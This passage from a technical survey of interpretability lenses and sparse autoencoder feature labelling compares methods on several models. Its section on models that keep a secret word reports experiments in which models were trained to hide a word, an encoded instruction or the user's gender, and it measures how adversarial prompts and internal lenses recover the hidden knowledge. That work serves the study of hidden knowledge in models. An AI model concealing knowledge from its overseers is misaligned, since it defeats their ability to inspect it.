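| Section headers in academic papers | 0.3 | Unrelated to the feature |

The first feature is in the top 0.1 per cent by kurtosis. It responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", even when the model isn't about to output "limit". The other three are typical of low-kurtosis features, which mostly handle syntax and bookkeeping. People can describe these features easily, but they need a phrase to do so, and the model rarely outputs that phrase.

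The kurtosis test is more likely to detect features that strongly promote a few words. Suppose a grammatical feature raises 5,000 of 100,000 otherwise normally distributed scores by three standard deviations. The scores' kurtosis is only about 1.4, although the feature's total squared effect is more than ten times that of the five-word example. The 15 per cent is therefore an estimate of how many features have a compact word label, and many others may influence which words the model outputs.

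Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoder features decompose the model's representations imperfectly. A single feature may combine components inside and outside the J-space, and a different dictionary could give a different percentage, so they use the analysis only as a rough first categorisation. J-space features tended to activate more strongly than the average feature, but less often in the later middle layers, so the percentage of dictionary features in the J-space does not measure their share of the activity at a typical token.

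### A tense without the word "past"

Some properties have a suitable word, but the J-lens doesn't rank it highly. Gurnee and colleagues built a linear probe for past tense from the difference between average activations on past-tense and other sentences, then removed the probe's J-space component. On a past-tense sentence, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, but the token "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

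They also found the opposite case. They showed the model a present-tense sentence and told it to imagine that the sentence was in the past tense. They repeated this with three other properties, for example by telling the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python. Across 24 examples per property, the instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, while the probes stayed within about one standard deviation of their baseline. Here the word reflects what the model is imagining rather than what it has detected in the text.

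Whether a word appears in the lens can depend on the task. When the model was asked to continue a passage that required the past tense, it used the tense correctly, but "past" never entered the lens's top ten. The word did appear at several positions in the same passage when the task was to say when the events took place.

Line lengths behave similarly. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46". This time numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". Across eleven passages, the swap reliably changed the stated length but not the line breaks.

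Even if a feature's name is a single token, the lens may list that name only when the model has to report the property or reason with it.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

The logit lens reveals little about the dark space, the 5 per cent of directions that have the least effect on the logits. Several studies have found that models use these directions for purposes that don't correspond to any word.

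*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* links the dark space to attention sinks. The weights that an attention head assigns to earlier positions must add up to 1, even when none of those positions is relevant. Heads therefore often put their spare weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Whatever the head copies from there should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP block writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely in the dark space. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers erase it. Removing the dark part from the first token alone damaged the model's predictions, while exchanging the dark parts of all the other tokens between texts did not cause the same damage. The paper concludes that the dark space mainly serves to support attention sinks.

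Entropy neurons make a model less confident by lengthening the residual stream vector. No single word names the directions they write to, because they change the probabilities of all words at once. To test how they work, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the final normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. When a text starts to repeat itself, entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

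Sparse autoencoders capture part of this space. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some frequently active dictionary entries detect directions that lie mostly within it. Some of these entries changed the spread of the model's predictions far more than a random baseline did.

Newer experiments suggest that the dark space does more than support attention sinks. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* shuffled the dark components of every token except the first between positions, in layers 20 to 23 of two models. One test used questions with a passage that contradicts a well-known fact. Shuffling reduced how often Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer from 88 to 22 per cent. Shuffling a comparison set of directions, which harmed ordinary text prediction equally, reduced it only to 81 per cent. On three sets of yes/no questions without a passage, shuffling the dark components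 lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the preference for the passage fell less, from 83 to 65 per cent.

Enlarging the dark component relative to the rest of the activation also increased both models' use of the passage, although in Llama the gain disappeared with stronger enlargement. The dark directions thus seem to help models use their context.

These directions are dark only with respect to $W_U$. Later layers can turn a dark component at a middle layer into one that affects the logits, as they must have done when shuffling changed the answers. The Jacobian lens could then detect the component if it affects particular words consistently across contexts. A general signal to rely on the passage would promote different words in each context, so averaging would probably hide it.

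### Who did what to whom

A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a lens could return the same list for both. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains this information in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They varied the word order and grammatical construction so that a probe could not rely on the first noun being the one acting.

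Probes on the full activation almost perfectly identified who acted and who was acted on. In all three models, probes on the J-space component did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same rank. In case these probes were too simple, the researchers also tried probes that can multiply coordinates together, since a representation might combine a person and a role that way.

The causal results were less consistent across models. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged the ability to keep the roles straight in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in the other two models. Gemma-3-27B-IT's size or its instruction training could explain the exception, but the study could not separate the two. The probes still show that a reader who has only the J-space component would miss a distinction that the model represents.

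### Concepts that take several tokens

Some concepts lack a J-lens vector only because the vocabulary splits their names into several tokens. The J-lens shows "phot" for photosynthesis and "black" for blackmail, and the reader has to guess the rest. "Black" could also be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the vectors of a phrase's tokens doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

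The concepts that a single token can name depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda and two colleagues found that this token and three similar ones rank highly in the J-lens on puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks in poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar features that single tokens cannot reveal.

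Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions of the J-lens. The first, the template lens, covers a list of about 12,700 common words, whatever their length in tokens. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages on different subjects that lead naturally up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages to get $\mu_w$, and calculate

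$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The result is a direction for detecting that the model is about to say $w$.

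In a test on 126 prompts whose unspoken intermediate step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens worked well for single tokens and much worse for longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens's templates can also be swapped to change the model's answer. When asked about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German". Swapping the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change.

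Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate step. When the next word was on its list, the lens's top ten words at the last layer included that word only 67 per cent of the time. A few words appeared in the lens's output for many unrelated texts, and the researchers deleted them from the list. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the list in advance.

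The second extension, the oracle lens, generates phrases instead of choosing them from a list. It requires training two more models. The reconstructor turns a phrase into a template vector, and the oracle takes an activation and outputs phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, closely reproduces the activation.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance on average. This isn't comparable with the 10 per cent for J-lens vectors, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that all directions varied about equally. Many of the phrases are easier to interpret than a list of tokens. At the indentation before the return statement of a faulty function, the oracle produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. At most other positions, it predicted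 the upcoming text.

The researchers expect the oracle lens to produce less invented content than a natural-language autoencoder, because its reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle is trained. But it reconstructs activations less accurately, and training two extra models makes it need by far the most compute of these lenses. Since the reconstructor is trained on template vectors, errors in the templates can also affect the phrases.

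*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, extracts a direction from the model's later activations, and compares that direction with the activation under study. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth in Llama-3.1-8B, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

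Gong and colleagues checked the extracted directions by splitting 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and comparing the direction extracted for each split word with the J-lens vectors of the whole words. The closest vector belonged to the right word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. When they instead used the J-lens vector of the first piece, or the average of the vectors for both pieces, the closest vector was the right one in at most 66.8 per cent of cases.

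They also ran the full method on 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, using five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the concept reached the top ten. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that uses a different backward pass to limit how much error builds up across layers.

| Method | Concept in the top ten, average over five models |
|---|---|
| Template lens | 21.7% |
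| Concept Lens, starting from the J-lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens, starting from the R-lens | 54.5% |

Most of Concept Lens's failures occurred because it never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the lens. The proposals also depend on the original prompt, so a concept is unlikely to become a candidate if neither the prompt nor a first token suggests it.

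## Naming learned features by the words they promote

Concept Lens and the other lenses described so far start from a whole activation, so they have to separate its features and name them at the same time. Researchers can also do this in two steps. They train a sparse autoencoder to find directions, then project each direction onto the vocabulary to get a list of words that may serve as its name.

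In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, with $\epsilon$ for the part of the activation $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, the word scores are (ignoring normalisation)

$$W_U h = W_U c + \sum_i z_i\,(W_U g_i) + W_U\epsilon.$$

The logit lens shows only this total. Projecting a single decoder direction gives $W_U g_i$, so other active features no longer interfere. The strength $z_i$ multiplies all the scores equally, so the ranking of words is the same wherever the feature is active. One matrix multiplication is enough to label a feature, without running the model on any text. The rows of $W_U$ still overlap, though, and a label can't be better than the dictionary. If a dictionary entry mixes two features, its list of words will mix them too.

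### From MLP weights to dictionary entries

The practice began with the MLP block, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues described in 2021 as a key–value memory. Each neuron has a key, the vector along which it reads the residual stream, and a value, the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues projected the values onto the vocabulary and interpreted the top words as concepts that the block promotes. In 2023, Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the projection to other trained weights, including the keys. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cautions that the projection may be less accurate for components inside the attention and MLP blocks than for the residual stream.

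Many neurons are polysemantic, so sparse dictionaries offered better candidates for naming. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) projected the decoder directions of autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small onto the vocabulary. For a typical feature at layer 8, the token scores formed roughly a bell curve, with a few related words scoring far above the rest. One feature's highest-scoring words, for example, were about statistics. Across features, the lowest-scoring words rarely had a recognisable theme.

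For some features, the distribution of scores across the vocabulary has two humps. Bloom and Lin call these partition features because they raise the scores of about half the vocabulary and lower the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. A list of ten words describes such a feature poorly. A short list can also make a feature look narrower than it is. The top words for feature 89 suggested that it promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters, but the full distribution showed that it promotes all-capital tokens in general.

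Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from bioinformatics to find such broad effects. They chose a set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing" or common girls' names, and tested whether those tokens ranked unusually high among a feature's scores. The test works only for sets that someone has thought of, and a high score can still mislead. One feature scored highly for boys' names but responded mostly to punctuation after words such as "he" and "his". It also raised the scores of titles such as "Mr", and its lowest-scoring words mostly concerned women.

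### What activates a feature and what it promotes

The words a decoder direction promotes describe only the feature's effect on the output. The usual alternative is to collect the passages on which the feature is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. The two descriptions can differ a lot. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

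A feature that promotes "war" can be active in a text that has not mentioned war, even if the feature's detecting and writing directions are the same. At the word "trade", for example, earlier layers may already have added a prediction of "war" to the residual stream, which activates the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions match both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature has a higher average activation on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model that contains it generates text, and do the same with two random features. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing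 would succeed a third of the time.

They compared descriptions based on activating examples, on vocabulary projection, and on the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The first three columns are for autoencoder features and the last is for individual neurons.

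| Basis of the description | Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
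| Examples and projection | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Activating examples beat projection on every input test. Projection did better on the output test in three settings but was clearly worse in Llama's residual stream. For Gemma's MLP features, projection's score of 37 per cent was barely better than guessing. Combining examples with projection gave better input results than either alone in all four settings, but beat projection alone on the output test in only two. Projection also takes much less compute, since finding activating examples requires running the model on a large body of text.

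Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar. In 23 they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, and in another 23 the projection gave a broader concept than the examples did. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Agreement is probably lower among features whose descriptions fail the tests.

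A list of promoted words can also help to find inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 features that appeared to be dead and built about 1,600 prompts for each, using the words from projection and amplification. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of the MLP features at least once. Nearly three quarters of these features needed only a start-of-text marker and one token. With so many attempts per feature, a single success doesn't show that the list is an accurate label, but the words were a useful starting point for the search.

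### Scoring a list on both sides

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how well projected words match a feature's inputs and effects. They sampled 100 residual-stream features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and kept the top 20 words for each feature. To calculate the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and found the most activating token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that appear among the 20 words.

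For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then find the listed word that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

with and without amplification. The output score is the difference. For a word near the top of a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the rise in one word's probability.

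A feature's input and output scores can differ widely. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B, whose top words are spellings of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if it had just read "primary". The feature's top words therefore matched what it detects but not what it promotes. In contrast, a feature at layer 22 whose top words are forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate amplification, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

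Gemma 2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which probably explains the "primary" feature. A direction that stores the current word can still resemble that word's embedding, and the projection then shows the word itself.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The few features that scored highly on both often promoted words that commonly appear with the top word on their list. For example, one feature had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it produced "lenses", which was further down.

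About 60 per cent of the features had an output score below 0.01, so amplifying them barely raised the probability of any listed word. This figure may overstate how often the lists are wrong, because the score uses one prompt and one word, and a feature that slightly promotes hundreds of verbs would score poorly.

### Selecting features for steering

Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose features for steering. They counted how many listed words the model wrote when they amplified a feature. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Selection also helped when they considered only later layers, so the gain did not come only from choosing features at the right depth. However, the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words, so some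 improvement is expected.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It scores the texts for how well they express the concept, how fluent they are and whether they follow the instruction. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
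| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when comparing their selected features with AxBench's original results. Compared with their own rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The average for selected features also excludes concepts whose features failed the threshold, so it does not cover the same concepts as the other averages. Prompting the model was still about twice as effective.

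### Query Lens

The "primary" feature promotes "school" only because later layers respond to it. Plain projection, like the logit lens, leaves out this indirect effect and keeps only the direct one. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the indirect effects. If a small change $u$ enters a later block, the block responds with approximately $J_k u$, where $J_k$ is the block's Jacobian. The change in the residual stream then becomes $(I+J_k)u$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With two later blocks, a decoder direction $g$ turns into

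$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,g = g + J_1g + J_2g + J_2J_1g.$$

The first term is the direct effect. $J_1g$ and $J_2g$ are each block's response to $g$, and $J_2J_1g$ is the second block's response to the first block's response. Query Lens carries the direction through all the later blocks in this way and multiplies the result by $W_U$. For example, suppose the rows of $W_U$ for "primary" and "school" have length 1 and are at right angles, $g$ equals the row for "primary", and a single later block responds by adding 2 units along the row for "school". Plain projection then gives "primary" a score of 1 and "school" a score of 0, while Query Lens raises the score for "school" to 2.

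The number of terms doubles with every block, but automatic differentiation can avoid computing them separately by carrying one vector through the layers in a single pass. The Jacobians depend on the input, so the researchers evaluate them on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. On GPT-2 small, three different samples gave largely the same lists. The J-lens is similar, but it also averages over later positions and was designed for whole activations.

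A second version of Query Lens describes inputs. It starts from the feature's encoder direction and works backwards through the earlier blocks to the embeddings. It then ranks tokens by how much replacing the current token with each one would increase the feature's reading.

Lee and colleagues tested lists of 25 words on autoencoder features from four small models. Their input score is almost the same as Arad and colleagues'. For the output score, they amplified a feature after 100 neutral openings, found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and calculated the share that were on the list. In the input columns below, the plain projection uses whichever of the encoder and decoder directions did better.

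| Model | Input, plain projection | Input, Query Lens | Output, plain projection | Output, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better at identifying the inputs. For outputs, it adds at most about one correct word per list, and even the best lists contain fewer than four of the 25 tokens the feature promotes most. Amplifying the feature and recording which logits change scored nearly as well on outputs, at 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. The tuned lens did no better than plain projection on this measure. Lee and colleagues think this is because its maps were trained on whole activations, which differ in size and structure from a single feature's direction.

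The lists also became easier to interpret. GPT-5-nano rated each list from 0 to 10 for how well it kept to one theme, and the average for decoder directions rose from 4.1–5.1 to 5.3–7.0. For a feature in an early layer of GPT-2 small, plain projection gave mostly word fragments, along with "biologist" and "ecology", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". But the rating measures only coherence, so a highly rated list can still misrepresent what the feature promotes.

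### Depth and kind of feature

How much the indirect effects matter depends on how many layers follow the feature. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the projection on another dictionary for Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers. The intermediate version includes each later block's response to the feature but not to the other later blocks.

| Layer | Output score, direct effect only | Output score, single responses added | Output score, all indirect effects | Relative variance, all indirect effects |
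|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

Relative variance is the share of the resulting vector's average squared length that varies with the context. At layer 7 only 11 per cent of that squared length is constant, so no fixed list of words could describe the feature's effect well. At layer 22 the effect varies much less, but plain projection already captures most of what matters, and the corrections add more noise than information.

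A list of words is therefore most reliable as a label for what a feature promotes when the feature is in roughly the last third of a model, especially if it strongly favours a few related words, as the "hair" feature does. The label is still incomplete, because at layer 22 the lists contained on average fewer than five of the 25 tokens that rose most.

In the first half of a model, the list may instead contain the word the model has just read, as it often did in Gemma 2. Such a list would be a misleading guide to the effect of steering. Early lists may not describe inputs in every model. In the two Gemma 3 models, which Lee and colleagues sampled from about a quarter of the way through, plain lists matched only about 2 per cent of the activating tokens. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the lists matched neither inputs nor outputs well, so activating examples and interventions are a better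 basis for labels there.

Some features have no suitable words at any layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that represent a token's position in the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* describes features that direct attention. Such a feature can change which earlier positions its own position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to its position, without resembling any token. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrices that an attention head uses to match positions can reveal this effect, but a vocabulary projection would not.

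A single list may also hide differences between the layers that respond to a feature. Lee and colleagues propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. In GPT-2 small, they fitted simplified linear maps from features to the responses of later layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, maps to the same layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.15 for maps to different layers. However, they compared the maps' column spaces, which contain the layers' responses, so the result is direct evidence that layers write to different subspaces but only indirect evidence about what they read.

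## What counts as recovering a feature

A list of promoted words can describe a direction well even if later layers never use that direction. Premise 5 of the case for vocabulary projections is that the model does use it. Interventions can test that premise, but a successful intervention doesn't prove everything people mean by "recovering a feature".

### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

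| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation: the activation contains information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation |
| 2. Accessibility: a stated kind of decoder can read the feature | The decoder's $R^2$ is within a chosen tolerance of 1 |
| 3. Identification: the method has found the feature's own direction | The learned direction matches the true one, apart from sign and length |
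| 4. Functional substitution: a reconstruction can stand in for the activation | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal use: the feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | Changing the feature has the expected effect |
| 6. Mechanistic explanation: the account describes the computation | It predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

A readable word list from a single prompt doesn't even show that the model represents a property, since a lens always ranks some words first. If a word for the property ranks higher over many prompts when the property is present than when it is absent, that is evidence of representation. A successful probe is also evidence of representation, and of accessibility if the probe is accurate enough. Neither result shows that the model uses the information.

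An ablation removes a direction from the activation, so it can provide evidence that the model uses that direction to produce its answer. But any large change to an activation may disturb the answer, so ablations need controls. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, reports 11 corrected answers after removing the direction for a false answer. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction corrected none, although removing the true answer's direction disturbed the output just as much. According to the paper, its scoring can count an answer as corrected when it was already right or got worse.

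A swap is more demanding because researchers predict a specific new answer in advance, as when replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. But a successful swap does not identify the feature's direction. Suppose a model represents France along (1, 0), a lens's direction for France is (0.6, 0.8), and later layers ignore the second coordinate. Adding 1.67 units along the lens's direction raises the France reading by 1, the same as adding 1 unit along the true direction, even though the two directions are 53 degrees apart.

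A substitution can also succeed when the features explain little. Some methods replace part of a model with learned features plus an error term for everything those features fail to capture, so the replacement matches the original on a given prompt by construction.

### Planted features

Testing identification requires knowing the true directions, which are unknown in a trained model. Researchers can instead make artificial activations from directions they choose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each sample. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if the decoder direction of at least one entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

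When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

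This is a hard test. The formula $k\log(d/k)$ gives about 100 dimensions, before constant factors, for recovering 20 active features out of 3,200, even if the decoder is given the directions. TopK succeeded, so recovery was possible at least when the features were equally common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

Shi and colleagues describe another artificial dataset, with correlated and hierarchical features, on which matching pursuit reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on finding features. Matching pursuit had used the overlaps between the true directions to improve its reconstructions. In Vompa's comparison, it also preserved Qwen3-4B's predictions better than a one-step autoencoder did, but that may not mean it found better features.

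A dictionary entry can have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. In a third controlled test, 22 features had a matching decoder direction with a cosine above 0.90, but 2 of the matching entries never activated when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 features.

Board-game models are more realistic because training arranges their features, and the rules of the game still determine the correct board state. On a chess model, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board. Linear probes scored 0.98, and dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored 0.01. The dictionaries had therefore found something the model had learned, but they recovered less than the activations contained. The test covers only the board properties researchers thought to list.

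### Models that keep a secret word

Artificial activations have no output words, so a vocabulary projection cannot be tested on them, but it can be tested on a language model trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the board game Taboo. The word did not appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

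The logit-lens method averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the model's response, excluded words in the response, and chose the highest. The other method used a ready-made sparse autoencoder and chose the entries with the highest average activation. The researchers tried ten prompts per model.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts | Correct guesses over all attempts |
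|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

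Both internal methods found the secret word far more often than asking the model did, so they can extract information about it from the activations. However, the researchers had picked layer 32 because the word often appeared there. Another model could also usually guess the word from the hints alone.

The group's follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two secrets, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. The researchers also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, because training a Taboo model on only a small set of game transcripts biases its activations towards the secret and makes internal methods unrealistically effective. A smaller language model then had to guess each secret with the help of lens tokens or autoencoder features.

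On ordinary prompts, tokens and written descriptions of features both improved the guesses in most settings, and tokens helped more. The same information taken from the original, untrained model mostly did not help, which suggests that the signal came from the secret. Some tokens were misleading, though. In the gender setting, another projection, which compares activations directly with token embeddings, sometimes listed words for both genders.

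Hardly any method worked on the Taboo models when they were prompted directly for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think that a model can refuse such a request without accessing the word. If so, a lens that doesn't find the word hasn't necessarily missed it, because the feature might not be active. Measuring a lens's misses requires a label for each activation, but a secret-word test provides only one correct answer per model.

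It also gives little information about false readings. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups activations into regions and labels each region with the tokens whose embeddings are most similar to its average. In 17 of 21 Taboo models, at least one candidate region had the hidden word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those models the word ranked first in at least one region. These counts don't show how many other candidates had plausible but wrong labels.

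### Learned dictionaries as a reference

By one estimate, about 15 per cent of features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a compact label in the J-lens. The estimate uses sparse autoencoder entries as stand-ins for the true features, so faults in the autoencoder's dictionary can make it inaccurate.

One fault is splitting, in which several dictionary entries represent a single feature. Shi and colleagues describe data generated from just two features, on which a random dictionary with 1,000 entries achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. A larger dictionary may therefore not recover more features. A dictionary that is too small can instead merge correlated features.

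In another fault, called absorption, a general entry stays inactive when a more specific one is active. Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and every text about a dog activates both at strength 1. Two entries that match these directions reconstruct the activation (1, 1) with a penalty of 2, the sum of their strengths. A single "dog" entry that writes (1, 1) reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41, the length of that vector. Training therefore favours an "animal" entry that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs.

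Every text that activates this entry is about an animal, so its strongest examples don't reveal the problem. Templeton and colleagues tested entries from Claude 3 Sonnet by having another model rate whether the concept was present when the entry was active. That test can catch an entry that activates when its concept is absent, but not one that fails to activate when its concept is present. Absorption also occurs in trained models. In Gemma-2-2B, researchers found an entry for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", where an entry specific to that word carried the information about its first letter.

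Retraining can also change the entries. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 entries each, 94 per cent of the entries in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Other training methods produced different features from different random starts. In another study, the unstable entries had weak individual effects but lay within a subspace that reappeared between runs. Retraining may therefore preserve the information but divide it into different directions.

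Finally, dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. A linear function of the activation can predict some of this remainder, so it is not just noise. The remainder can also affect behaviour. In one study of circuits, removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. If a lens and a dictionary disagree about an activation, either could be wrong, and both could miss something in the remainder.

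### Dictionaries kept close to random

A dictionary with these faults might still score well on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, while everything else trained normally. The main experiments used the middle of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 entries.

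| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
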